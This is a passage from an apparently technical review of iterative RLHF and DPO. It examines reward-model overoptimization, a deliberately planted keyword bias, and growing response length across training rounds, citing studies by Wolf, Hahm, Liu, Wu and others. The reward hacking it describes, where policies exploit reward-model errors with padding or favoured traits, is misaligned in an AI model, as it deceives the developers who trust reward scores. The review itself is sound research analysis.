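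A low MMD doesn't prove agreement, because MMD doesn't depend on which answers get which scores. A reward model that ranked every answer in reverse would have an MMD near zero if the scores were spread symmetrically around their average. In the fourth round, the runs that kept only the newest comparisons had a consistently low MMD but lower gold scores than the pooled runs.

### Keeping old comparisons and old reward models

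Pooling did best from the second round onward, and its lead was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Wolf and colleagues also tried drawing a sample from all rounds so that the training set stayed the same size. This did only slightly better than keeping the newest comparisons, and it hardly mattered whether the sample repeated instructions. They attribute pooling's success to the larger amount of data. Another possible reason is that a restarted policy produces the same kinds of answers during training as earlier policies did, and a reward model trained without the old comparisons may no longer penalize the flaws in those answers. With pooling, training the reward model takes more computation every round.

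Developers could instead keep the old reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues tested combining scores within a single round, using five reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds. When they used the lowest of the five scores, the policy could earn a high reward only for answers that all five models rated well. Together with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, this prevented overoptimization in their PPO runs. Averaging the scores protects less because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average.

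Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from different rounds, each trained on a different policy's answers. With 70-million-parameter reward models, using the average score worked no better than using the newest model alone, possibly because the weak first-round model still contributed a quarter of the score in the fourth round. Merging the reward models by averaging their weights gave similar results and took less compute to run. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked substantially better and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Combining reward models can only reduce errors that the models don't share, so rater bias would remain.

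### Restarting or continuing

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Continuing from the last policy, with a constant-size sample of comparisons, gave the worst results. These runs began each later round at a high KL divergence, overoptimized again in the second round, and didn't recover, with mean gold scores that never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted the policy improved every round. Both sets of runs retrained the reward model every round, so the difference must come from what the policy carried over.

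Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy still produces, so a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little room to improve. Fresh labels would also be much less useful, because the two answers in each pair would be almost identical. This is the closest their study comes to showing a side effect that builds up over rounds, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from gold scores rather than a measure of diversity.

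Starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better. The average gold score rose steadily over the rounds, especially with the larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover. Restarting also has a drawback, because each policy must relearn everything within its 6,000 steps.

The continuing runs also moved the anchor to each new starting policy, but the penalty was too weak for the anchor to have had much effect. The experiment is therefore a good test of the starting point, but it provides little evidence about whether a moving anchor compounds a shared bias.

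Training can continue from the same policy without collapsing. In another of Asghari and colleagues' methods, both the reward model and the policy update after every 64 comparisons, and the policy never restarts. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, so even very frequent updates weren't enough. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Without the constant, training pushes one answer in a pair down exactly as hard as it pushes the other up. The constant tilts training slightly towards answers the policy already gives. They also chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. With both changes, the method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the method without rounds at 200,000.

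Stopping each round earlier is a simpler safeguard. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a production model adopted a limit of this kind after one version overfitted its reward model.

### Can retraining make the errors worse?

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the side effects can compound. The policy determines which answers the reward model learns from next, but standard training ignores this influence. The policy may then settle on poor answers that score highly, and the feedback on those answers may reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. Wolf and colleagues make a related point about stability. A reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining may never produce a stable reward model, because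 a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy.

Gauthier and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a toy setting, where an "answer" is a point in ten-dimensional space and the best point is known. They updated a small neural reward model 4,000 times, using a memory of only 50 samples. The policy first approached the best point and then drifted away. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values. Using a larger reward model could reduce the drift substantially. Wolf and colleagues also got better results with their larger reward models.

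The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 short rounds with Llama-3.2-1B and compared the resulting standard policy with policies trained with a correction for their influence on the reward model. Another language model judged the answers blind. One corrected policy won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but its correction used the simulated rater's preferences when choosing answers, which gave it information that the standard policy lacked. A version that didn't use those preferences won 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These results suggest that the correction helps, but because they compare only final policies, they don't establish that the standard policy got worse from round to round.

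### One planted bias over five rounds

We can't tell from a gold score which side effect is growing. A low score could reflect padding, flattery, repetition or nonsense, and Wolf and colleagues didn't measure length, sycophancy or diversity separately. They also capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for length to grow. If the gold model was biased towards length, it would have scored longer answers as better. Their models are tiny by current standards, and developers' policy and reward models may behave differently.

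Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, followed a single trait over five rounds in a larger model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to produce good answers that kept mentioning "AI" and poor or harmful answers that didn't. When two answers had similar content, the rater, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Mentions of "AI" could therefore become more common only because they came with better answers, much as answers can get longer because length comes with useful information.

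Before RLHF, 19% of answers contained the keyword, and one round of PPO raised this to 100%. For each later round, Hahm and colleagues collected labels on the best policy's answers to 2,560 new prompts and added them to the pool. They then trained a new reward model and restarted PPO from the initial model. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but answer quality also improved more slowly in those rounds. Because every round restarted at 19%, the rise was repeated and later weakened but did not compound.

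The pooled comparisons changed as follows:

| Where the keyword appears | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer only | 41.2% | 28.5% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Both answers | 3.1% | 34.4% | 49.7% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| Neither answer | 55.6% | 37.0% | 27.8% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| Rejected answer only | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The last row amounts to about six of 5,120 pairs in the first round and about six of 15,360 in the fifth. The four later rounds therefore added almost no pairs in which the rater preferred an answer without the keyword to one with it. GPT-4.1 would probably have preferred the answer without the keyword if the two were of similar quality, but in about 95% of the new pairs both answers contained it. Theory predicts this shortage of mixed pairs once nearly all answers share a trait.

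Hahm and colleagues attribute the slower spread to dilution, because pairs that linked the keyword to quality made up a shrinking share of the pool. Dilution may not be the whole explanation. In a separate test, they mixed such pairs into ordinary preference data and picked the highest-scoring of several answers. The keyword became more common even when the pairs made up only 5% of the data, well below their 16.9% share in the fifth round.

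A more accurate reward model might not have stopped the spread either. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, and all of them rated answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar. When these models chose among the policy's own answers, they still favoured those with the keyword, because those answers were better. Hahm and colleagues planted this link between keyword and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates similar links.

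## Iterated DPO experiments: response length round by round

Experiments with repeated DPO give better evidence about answer length than the simulations do, because researchers often publish the average after each round. In the experiments below, a reward model or the policy itself labels the answers, and nobody retrains the judge on new human comparisons.

### Why one round of DPO lengthens answers

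The reward implied by a DPO policy, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can score any answer, not only those in the training data. Park and colleagues used it to investigate why DPO had doubled the length of answers when the training pairs barely favoured longer ones. Length had little or no relation to the reward for answers from the training data, but it explained 30–46% of the variation in reward for answers the trained policy wrote. The learned reward was roughly independent of length within the range of the training data and higher for longer answers beyond it.

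In a dialogue run with $\beta = 0.1$, answers became almost twice as long as the supervised model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. Over the rest of the two passes, length and KL divergence increased further, but the win rate did not improve.

In a second round, a judge evaluates these long answers. If the judge prefers them, the new pairs contain a preference for length in a range the old pairs never covered, and the policy can extrapolate to even longer answers.

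### Eleven series of lengths

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used Starling-RM-34B, a public reward model, as the judge.

Three other papers used PairRM, a much smaller preference model (0.4 billion parameters) that compares two answers directly. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, tried it with DPO, IPO and their own method, SPPO. IPO pushes the margin between two answers towards a fixed value, whereas DPO always rewards a wider margin. SPPO raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to how far its estimated win rate is from 50%. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, compared the policy's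 new answers with older ones from a dataset. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, modified SPPO to give less weight to pairs of nearly identical answers.

In Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, there was no outside judge during the DPO rounds. The policy scored its own answers.

All five papers report the average length, in characters, of answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. In every series, each round continued training from the previous round's policy.

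| Experiment | Judge | Judge renewed with new human labels? | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B, DPO | The policy itself | No, but it changes with the policy | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenChat 7B, DPO | Starling-RM-34B | No | 1,376 | about 2,060 | – | about 5,600 |
| Liu and colleagues, OpenChat 7B, DPO with length penalty from round 2 | Starling-RM-34B | No | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 |
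| Wu and colleagues, Mistral 7B, DPO | PairRM | No | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral 7B, IPO | PairRM | No | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral 7B, SPPO | PairRM | No | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, SPPO | PairRM | No | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |
| Bai, Zhang and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, DPO | PairRM | No | 916 | 1,598 | 1,717 | 1,717 |
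| Bai, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, DPO | PairRM | No | 1,899 | 1,979 | 1,939 | 1,930 |
| Chen and colleagues, Mistral 7B, S-SPPO | PairRM | No | 1,622 | 2,039 | 2,206 | 2,326 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, S-SPPO | PairRM | No | 1,975 | 2,114 | 2,208 | 2,287 |

The self-judging series meets the definition of compounding, though it has only two rounds of DPO, which added 460 and then 1,000 characters. Liu and colleagues' plain DPO probably meets it too, adding about 680 characters in the first round and about 3,540 in the next two combined. In the other series, response length grows more slowly in later rounds, levels off or falls. In every series from 2025 and 2026, the first round added the most.

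Most of these series resemble RLHF with a frozen reward model. A policy that judges itself does change from round to round, but it gets no new human labels, which might penalize answers that have become too long. The table therefore doesn't show whether length compounds when a developer refreshes the reward model.

### How much of the win rate is length

After three rounds, Liu and colleagues' plain DPO model wrote answers about four times as long as the original model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. They describe the excess as meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. One sample answer, to a question about why the moon is visible by day, is a numbered list of explanations, the first of which includes the claim that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

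The same model did well on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answer to each instruction with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, AlpacaEval's developers also publish a length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then calculate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

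The 5,600-character model had a raw win rate of 57.6% and a length-controlled win rate of 45.5%, so length accounted for about 12 points. (Liu and colleagues' text gives 12% as the length-controlled win rate, but their results table shows that this must be the gap.) The original model's answers were shorter than GPT-4's, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 12.4% to 17.7%.

Even the adjusted figure of 45.5% is far above the 29.6% from one round of DPO. The later rounds seem to have made the answers both better and longer, as theory predicts when every round's reward contains the same bias and the anchor moves. The adjustment is imperfect because it removes credit for length whether or not the extra text is useful, and it corrects for GPT-4's preferences, which may differ from a user's.

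Other tests were less favourable. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the win rate rose from 13.0% to 22.1% after one round of DPO, then fell to 18.1% after three. With 500 queries, each of the last two figures has a standard error of nearly two points, so the fall is at most weak evidence of a real decline. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several turns, the score fell from 6.59 to 6.50 and then to 6.41 out of 10.

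Wu and colleagues' IPO series shows more clearly how length can produce an apparent improvement. In the second round, answers grew by 967 characters and the raw win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1%.

### A length penalty inside the DPO loss

Liu and colleagues stopped most of the growth with a penalty that Park and colleagues had derived for single-round DPO. The derivation starts by subtracting $\alpha$ from the reward for every token, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The best policy then becomes

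$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\right)$$

The same steps as in the derivation of ordinary DPO then give the new loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)\right)$$

Only the last term differs from ordinary DPO. It attributes part of the judge's preference to length, so the policy doesn't have to learn that part. Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. With Liu and colleagues' value, $\alpha = 0.02$, the length term is 2, so the loss assigns 88% probability to the judge's choice before the policy has changed. The pair therefore has little influence on training. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the loss initially assigns only 12% probability to the judge's choice,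 and the pair starts with about seven times as much influence.

Liu and colleagues applied no penalty in the first round, because leading models on AlpacaEval already wrote about 2,000 characters and theirs started well below that. They applied it in the second and third rounds, when the average length was 1,938 and 2,045 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose each round, from 29.4% to 42.1% to 50.5%. The raw rate after the third round was almost the same, at 50.3%, because by then the answers were as long as GPT-4's. The average Starling score of the answers in the training pairs also rose each round, from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31, so the policy could raise its Starling score without writing more.

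Under a moving anchor, any mismatch between the penalty and the judge's bias adds up over the rounds. Here the average length fell by 120 characters in one round and rose by 107 in the next with the same $\alpha$. The penalty's effect on the policy depends on $\alpha/\beta$, and Liu and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each round, so the penalty's real strength may have varied. Park and colleagues found that with a strong penalty, the implied reward favoured shorter answers on the training data but still favoured longer ones among the answers the policy wrote itself. A developer who checks the penalty on old data could therefore wrongly conclude that it is strong enough.

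The penalized model also got worse at mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, was 73.7% after the first round, 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Almost all of the fall came in the second round, so it looks like a one-time loss. That round introduced the length penalty, which may have discouraged the written steps that these problems usually require. But it was also the first round to use answers from the policy itself. The first round used the two best answers in Nectar, a public dataset of ranked answers from other models. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K results for repeated DPO without the penalty, which would help separate the two explanations.

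Repeated DPO doesn't always lower math accuracy. Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Zephyr for three rounds without a length penalty. Llama 3's GSM8K accuracy rose in each round, from 76.7% to 80.1%, while Zephyr's fell from 45.5% after the first round to 43.2% after the third.

Liu and colleagues suggest training a separate model to recognise verbosity and using its score in place of the token count. That would avoid penalising a proof just for being long, but the policy could then learn to exploit the verbosity model's mistakes.

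### Growth under a judge with little taste for length

The judge, Starling, favours longer answers, which may explain some of this growth but not necessarily all of it. When Liu and colleagues drew 64 answers per instruction from their finished model and used Starling to select one, the selected answers averaged 2,340 characters, 14% more than ordinary answers.

When Wu and colleagues had PairRM pick the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model, by contrast, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, 9% shorter than ordinary answers. After the first, second and third rounds of SPPO, its picks were only 46, 16 and 11 characters longer than average. Yet training against PairRM lengthened Mistral's answers in every round under all three objectives.

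The policy may have extrapolated, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. The choice of pairs may also have made answers longer. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst. If the worst answers were often very short, training would push the policy away from short answers even if the best ones were only average in length. Comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in each round would help to settle this. In either case, a policy can learn to write longer answers from the choices of a judge that passes a simple test for length bias.

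Training details also affect how much responses lengthen. The company Snorkel had earlier trained and released a model using three rounds of DPO, with the same starting Mistral model and the same judge. Wu and colleagues split the prompts the same way, but their own DPO run reached 2,189 characters, while Snorkel's model reached 2,736, twice the growth over the same number of rounds. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings to maximize the win rate as judged by PairRM in each round, so they weren't deliberately limiting length.

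Counting rounds can therefore mislead, because some rounds move the policy further than others. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, deliberately make each round go further. After training on a round's pairs, their method, APO, extrapolates the policy in the direction it has just moved, by a fraction $\alpha$ of that movement (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the length penalty). The extrapolated policy becomes the next round's anchor. After two rounds, the policy is

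$$\pi \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two rounds of APO are equivalent to 2.5 ordinary rounds if the reward stays the same. A preference for length shared across the rounds would also be multiplied by 2.5. He et al. found that two rounds of APO on Mistral 7B matched three rounds of ordinary DPO on raw win rate (37.5% against 37.7%), with noticeably shorter answers. Comparing the methods by round number would therefore give a different result from comparing them at equal win rates.

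### The flat series, and what the later work adds

Bai, Zhang and colleagues also used PairRM, but response length levelled off in their DPO runs. Zephyr's answers grew by 682 characters in the first round, 119 in the second and none in the third. Llama 3's grew by 80 and then shrank slightly. The most obvious difference from Wu and colleagues' set-up is the source of the answers. In each round, the policy wrote one new answer per prompt, and PairRM ranked it with two existing answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training used the best and worst of the three, so every pair included at least one answer from the dataset. Those answers don't get longer as the policy changes, which may have limited the growth in length, much as original data limited drift in Ferbach and colleagues' image experiments. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the source of the answers,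 and the runs also differ in their starting models and training settings.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues mainly studied a bonus for exploring answers unlike those the policy had already produced. The bonus barely changed Llama 3's response lengths, but with it Zephyr's went from 1,633 to 1,655 and then 1,739, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 27.2% to 26.9% in the last round. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have caused the late rise in length, because making an answer longer is an easy way to make it differ from earlier ones. The effect is small and appeared in one model, but it suggests that encouraging diversity can worsen another side effect, length growth.

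Chen and colleagues tried to correct a different error in PairRM, which often gives one answer an extreme win probability when the two answers mean nearly the same thing. Their method, S-SPPO, measures how similar the preferred and rejected answers are in meaning and moves the estimated win rate towards 50% when they are close. It also pushes the model's internal representations of the two answers apart. For Llama 3, this raised the length-controlled win rate after three rounds from 38.8% to 41.0%. Even with these changes, the answers kept getting longer from round to round, and in Chen and colleagues' own measurements they were longer than plain SPPO's in every round.

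They also report that plain SPPO's Arena-Hard score on Llama 3 fell from 31.0% to 30.1% and then 29.8%, which they call a severe collapse. I wouldn't put much weight on this decline, because it is smaller than the standard error of a single score. On Mistral, plain SPPO's score rose from 18.7% to 23.3% over the same three rounds.

Chen and colleagues' paper is more useful for a reason it doesn't discuss. They generated new answers from Wu and colleagues' released SPPO models and from the models those started with. The average lengths came out differently, by as much as 173 characters for the same model, and so did the growth per round:

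| Characters added by SPPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, measured by Wu and colleagues | 179 | 164 | 144 |
| Mistral 7B, measured by Chen and colleagues | 406 | 144 | 122 |
| Llama 3 8B, measured by Wu and colleagues | 63 | 59 | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B, measured by Chen and colleagues | 35 | 60 | 58 |

Mistral's growth is almost steady in the first measurement, but in the second it is a large jump followed by much smaller steps. For Llama 3, growth slows in one measurement and speeds up in the other. The most likely cause is a difference in how the two teams generated the test answers, such as the sampling settings. Length rose in every round in both measurements, but we can't tell from them whether the growth compounded, and small differences between series from different papers mean little. The jump to 5,600 characters and the growth in the self-judging series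 are far too large to be explained by differences in how the answers were generated.

### A policy that scores itself

Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that could improve along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 example evaluations, based on human rankings. In each round of DPO, the model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair.

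The scoring instructions mentioned length, at least indirectly. The fourth point required an answer to be comprehensive and well organised but allowed slight room for improvement in conciseness, and the fifth required it to contain no extraneous information. Answers still grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second.

Part of the acceleration may come from the amount of training, since the first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The second run wasn't necessarily longer in proportion, because Yuan and colleagues stopped each run according to validation results. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues give no length-controlled figures, and they acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gains.

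Meanwhile, the judge appeared to improve. Its agreement with people on which of two answers was better rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. But this test used answers that people had written for Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, so it didn't measure how well the model ranked its own answers, which had more than doubled in length. A judge can improve on a fixed test while its preference for longer answers continues to shape the policy. Checking for that would require people to rank the latest policy's answers.

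### Would new labels have stopped the growth?

AlpacaEval gives a rough idea of what GPT-4 would have done as a rater in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Starling had learned from GPT-4's rankings of other models' answers, but GPT-4 had never judged this policy's answers during training. In the benchmark, GPT-4 preferred the policy's 5,600-character answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 57.6% of the time. It preferred the penalized model's answers, which were about 2,000 characters long, only 50.3% of the time.

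So retraining Starling on GPT-4's choices might not have helped, because much of the growth in length could be rater bias rather than proxy error. But GPT-4 did not consistently prefer longer answers. On MT-Bench, where it scored one model's answers at a time instead of comparing two, it gave the long-winded model 6.41 and the penalized one 7.02. Retraining the reward model on scores like these might have slowed the growth.

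Wu and colleagues' runs gave some signs that GPT-4, as the judge, did not always reward longer answers. Between the second and third rounds, answers kept getting longer with both DPO and IPO, but DPO's raw win rate fell from 24.5% to 23.4% and IPO's from 23.4% to 22.5%. However, these win rates came from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, whereas new training labels would compare two answers from the current policy, both probably long.

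There is little evidence from human judges. Yuan and colleagues compared pairs of answers to 50 instructions themselves, with three people judging each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. The models from later rounds beat the supervised baseline by growing margins. The judges evidently didn't reject answers for being around 2,500 characters long, but the comparison didn't control for length, so they may have preferred better content, more content, or both.

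## Developers' reports on several rounds with new human labels

According to Dong and colleagues, open-source groups usually cannot feasibly collect human labels for every new policy. Most evidence on refreshed reward models therefore comes from a few well-funded developers. These developers wrote mainly to explain how they built their models, and they measured side effects only in passing.

### What each round renewed and what it kept

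Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran their weekly loop for about five weeks. Crowdworkers supplied 22,000 comparisons of answers from successive RLHF policies. The team added these to 96,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from earlier models.

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models, describes 14 weekly batches of labels, with 1.4 million comparisons in all, and five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta calls these policies versions, but they count as rounds here because each followed new labelling on the way to the same release. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes three rounds for another open model.

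| Pipeline | New labels | Policy starts each round from | Side effects tracked over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers compare the latest policies' answers; old comparisons stay in the pool | Context-distilled model | None of the four |
| *Llama 2* | Annotators compare the latest policies' answers; old and public comparisons stay in the pool | Base model | Diversity; length only indirectly |
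| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | Annotators compare answers from several checkpoints; developers add pairs against known exploits | Supervised model | None in the account of the rounds |

(A context-distilled model has learned to behave as if it always had a long prompt in front of it, in this case one showing how a helpful assistant talks.)

All three developers restarted the policy each round, the choice that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. In Llama 2, however, side effects could still carry over between rounds, because the restarted policy learned from the previous policy's answers. Until V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the most recent policy wrote several answers to each prompt and the next policy, starting from fresh weights, learned to imitate the answers that the reward model scored highest. This is in effect the retraining loop that Ferbach and colleagues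 analysed, with a reward model that improves between rounds.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar link between rounds. Each round combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO on the newest preference data. For the supervised part, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the previous round's best checkpoint, and kept the one with the highest reward.

Selection of this kind can change a policy a lot. Suppose 1% of answers have a feature that the reward model always ranks first. With 30 samples per prompt, about 26% of the selected answers have the feature. Raters then get one chance to object before the next round. If the next policy reproduces that share and the reward model doesn't change, nearly all the answers selected in that round will have the feature.

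### Later comparisons are harder to judge

In theory, new human labels would help less if better answers were harder to rank, and both Anthropic and Meta found that they were. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons between answers from the initial models. Agreement was 70% for answers that an earlier reward model had selected from several samples, and 67% for answers from the RLHF policies. At Meta, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically over the batches, while "significantly better" became rarer. The reward model learned little from those near-ties. On Meta's helpfulness test set, it agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the clearest pairs but only 54.7% of the least clear, where chance would give 50%.

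Meta attributes the trend to better policies, whose answers are closer in quality, though it also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time. When two answers are about equally good, a rater has little basis for choosing except length, tone or agreeableness, so bias toward those traits may decide a larger share of the later labels, though neither developer checked this.

The new labels did improve quality. Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from the initial models, and the other was an even mixture of initial, selected and RLHF answers. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because the sets were the same size, the gain did not come only from having more labels. However, the experiment measured overall preference, and a cap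 of 128 tokens per answer left little room for answers to grow longer.

Some overoptimization remained after the weekly updates. When crowdworkers compared checkpoints from the final training run, the policy had improved much less than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to dialogues that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers held entire conversations with the policies. The reward model also typically scored the final policies' answers above those of professional writers, although crowdworkers preferred the main policy to the writers only about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policies had overfitted to the reward model. This may be the same mismatch that recurred in every round of Wolf and colleagues' simulation, so it doesn't show that errors built up.

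Meta looked for overoptimization by scoring its policies with a second reward model, trained on a variety of public preference data. The two models' scores didn't diverge, and *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped prevent this. The result is some evidence that the policies weren't exploiting errors specific to Meta's own reward model. But if both models gave higher scores to long answers, their scores would not have diverged as the answers got longer.

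### Diversity fell on factual prompts

Bai and colleagues worried that loss of entropy would make their new comparisons less varied, so they showed crowdworkers answers from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training. They published no measure of diversity by round.

Meta measured the diversity of answers from successive versions of its model. Its researchers drew 25 answers to each of ten creative prompts, such as "Write a poem", and ten factual ones, such as asking for a country's capital. They then computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of each answer overlaps with the others, so a high score means little diversity. They repeated this at 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely words more likely, so Self-BLEU normally falls.

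On creative prompts, raising the temperature lowered Self-BLEU, a measure of how similar a model's responses are to one another, much as it did for the supervised model. On factual prompts, raising the temperature had less effect over successive policies, until even high temperatures produced little variety.

A shallow slope is a sign of lopsided odds. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two answers to the power $1/T$. At $T = 1.5$, a 95:5 split becomes 88:12, but a split of 99.9 to 0.1 only becomes 99:1. If every round favours the same answer and multiplies its odds, the slope should therefore flatten, as it does on factual prompts. With poems, no single wording wins every time, so the preferences of different rounds may partly cancel.

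This is the best evidence in these reports that a side effect grew over rounds with new human labels. It is also the least worrying form of that side effect, since most people want the same answer each time they ask for a capital city. Meta tested only ten prompts of each kind and published curves without a table of values, so it is hard to say whether the change per round was constant, growing or shrinking. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so it wouldn't detect a shared theme in poems that are worded differently. Two curves can also have similar slopes while one has higher Self-BLEU throughout.

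Meta also worked against the loss of diversity. It had annotators compare answers from two model variants, sampled at varying temperatures. For rejection sampling, Meta found that the RLHF policy gave its best answers at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 when it drew 10 to 100 samples, and that the temperature had to be adjusted as the policy changed. Developers who left the temperature unchanged might have seen diversity fall faster.

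### A skill lost in the third round

In Llama 2's early rounds, each version was trained only on answers from the round before, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. Meta's researchers noticed from reading outputs that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

A refreshed reward model doesn't prevent this kind of loss. If V2 rarely rhymed well, few good rhymes reached V3's training set, however highly the reward model scored them. The loss could then carry over to V4, whose training answers would all come from V3.

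Meta responded by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds, including V1 and V2. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures. Ferbach and colleagues similarly used original data to stop the drift in their image experiments. Developers worried about length or flattery face a trade-off, because old answers preserve old faults along with old skills. Whether this matters depends on how well the latest reward model filters out the faults.

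### Response length over fourteen batches

Meta didn't publish the average length of answers from V1 to V5 on a fixed set of prompts. The nearest substitute is a table describing the answers that annotators compared each week, which covers both preferred and rejected answers. Six of the 14 batches show the pattern:

| Batch | Tokens per response | Tokens per prompt | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example, with earlier turns |
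|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 25 | 4.4 | 547 |
| 3 | 196 | 20 | 3.9 | 603 |
| 5 | 163 | 47 | 3.7 | 604 |
| 8 | 212 | 33 | 3.6 | 670 |
| 11 | 251 | 32 | 3.8 | 812 |
| 14 | 259 | 32 | 4.3 | 1,008 |

Responses were 63% longer in the last batch than in the first. Most of the growth came between the fifth and eleventh batches, when length rose by 88 tokens, while the last three batches added only 8. Length appears to rise and then level off, but the series is not clean.

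The batch data in *Llama 2* are heavily confounded. Meta asked annotators to begin with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, which usually need longer answers. The mixture of models also changed from batch to batch, and *Llama 2* doesn't match batches to rounds, so a jump between two batches can't be attributed to a particular policy.

Meta partly attributes the growth in total tokens per example to a deliberate increase in multi-turn dialogues. But the average number of turns was almost the same in the first and last batches, so it can't explain the difference in tokens between those two. Longer responses earlier in each dialogue probably contributed. The data don't include the gap in length between preferred and rejected responses in each batch, which would be the most useful number. A steady gap in favour of longer responses would suggest that the raters were contributing to the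 growth, and a shrinking or reversed gap would suggest that they had begun to counteract it.

### Patching a reward model between rounds

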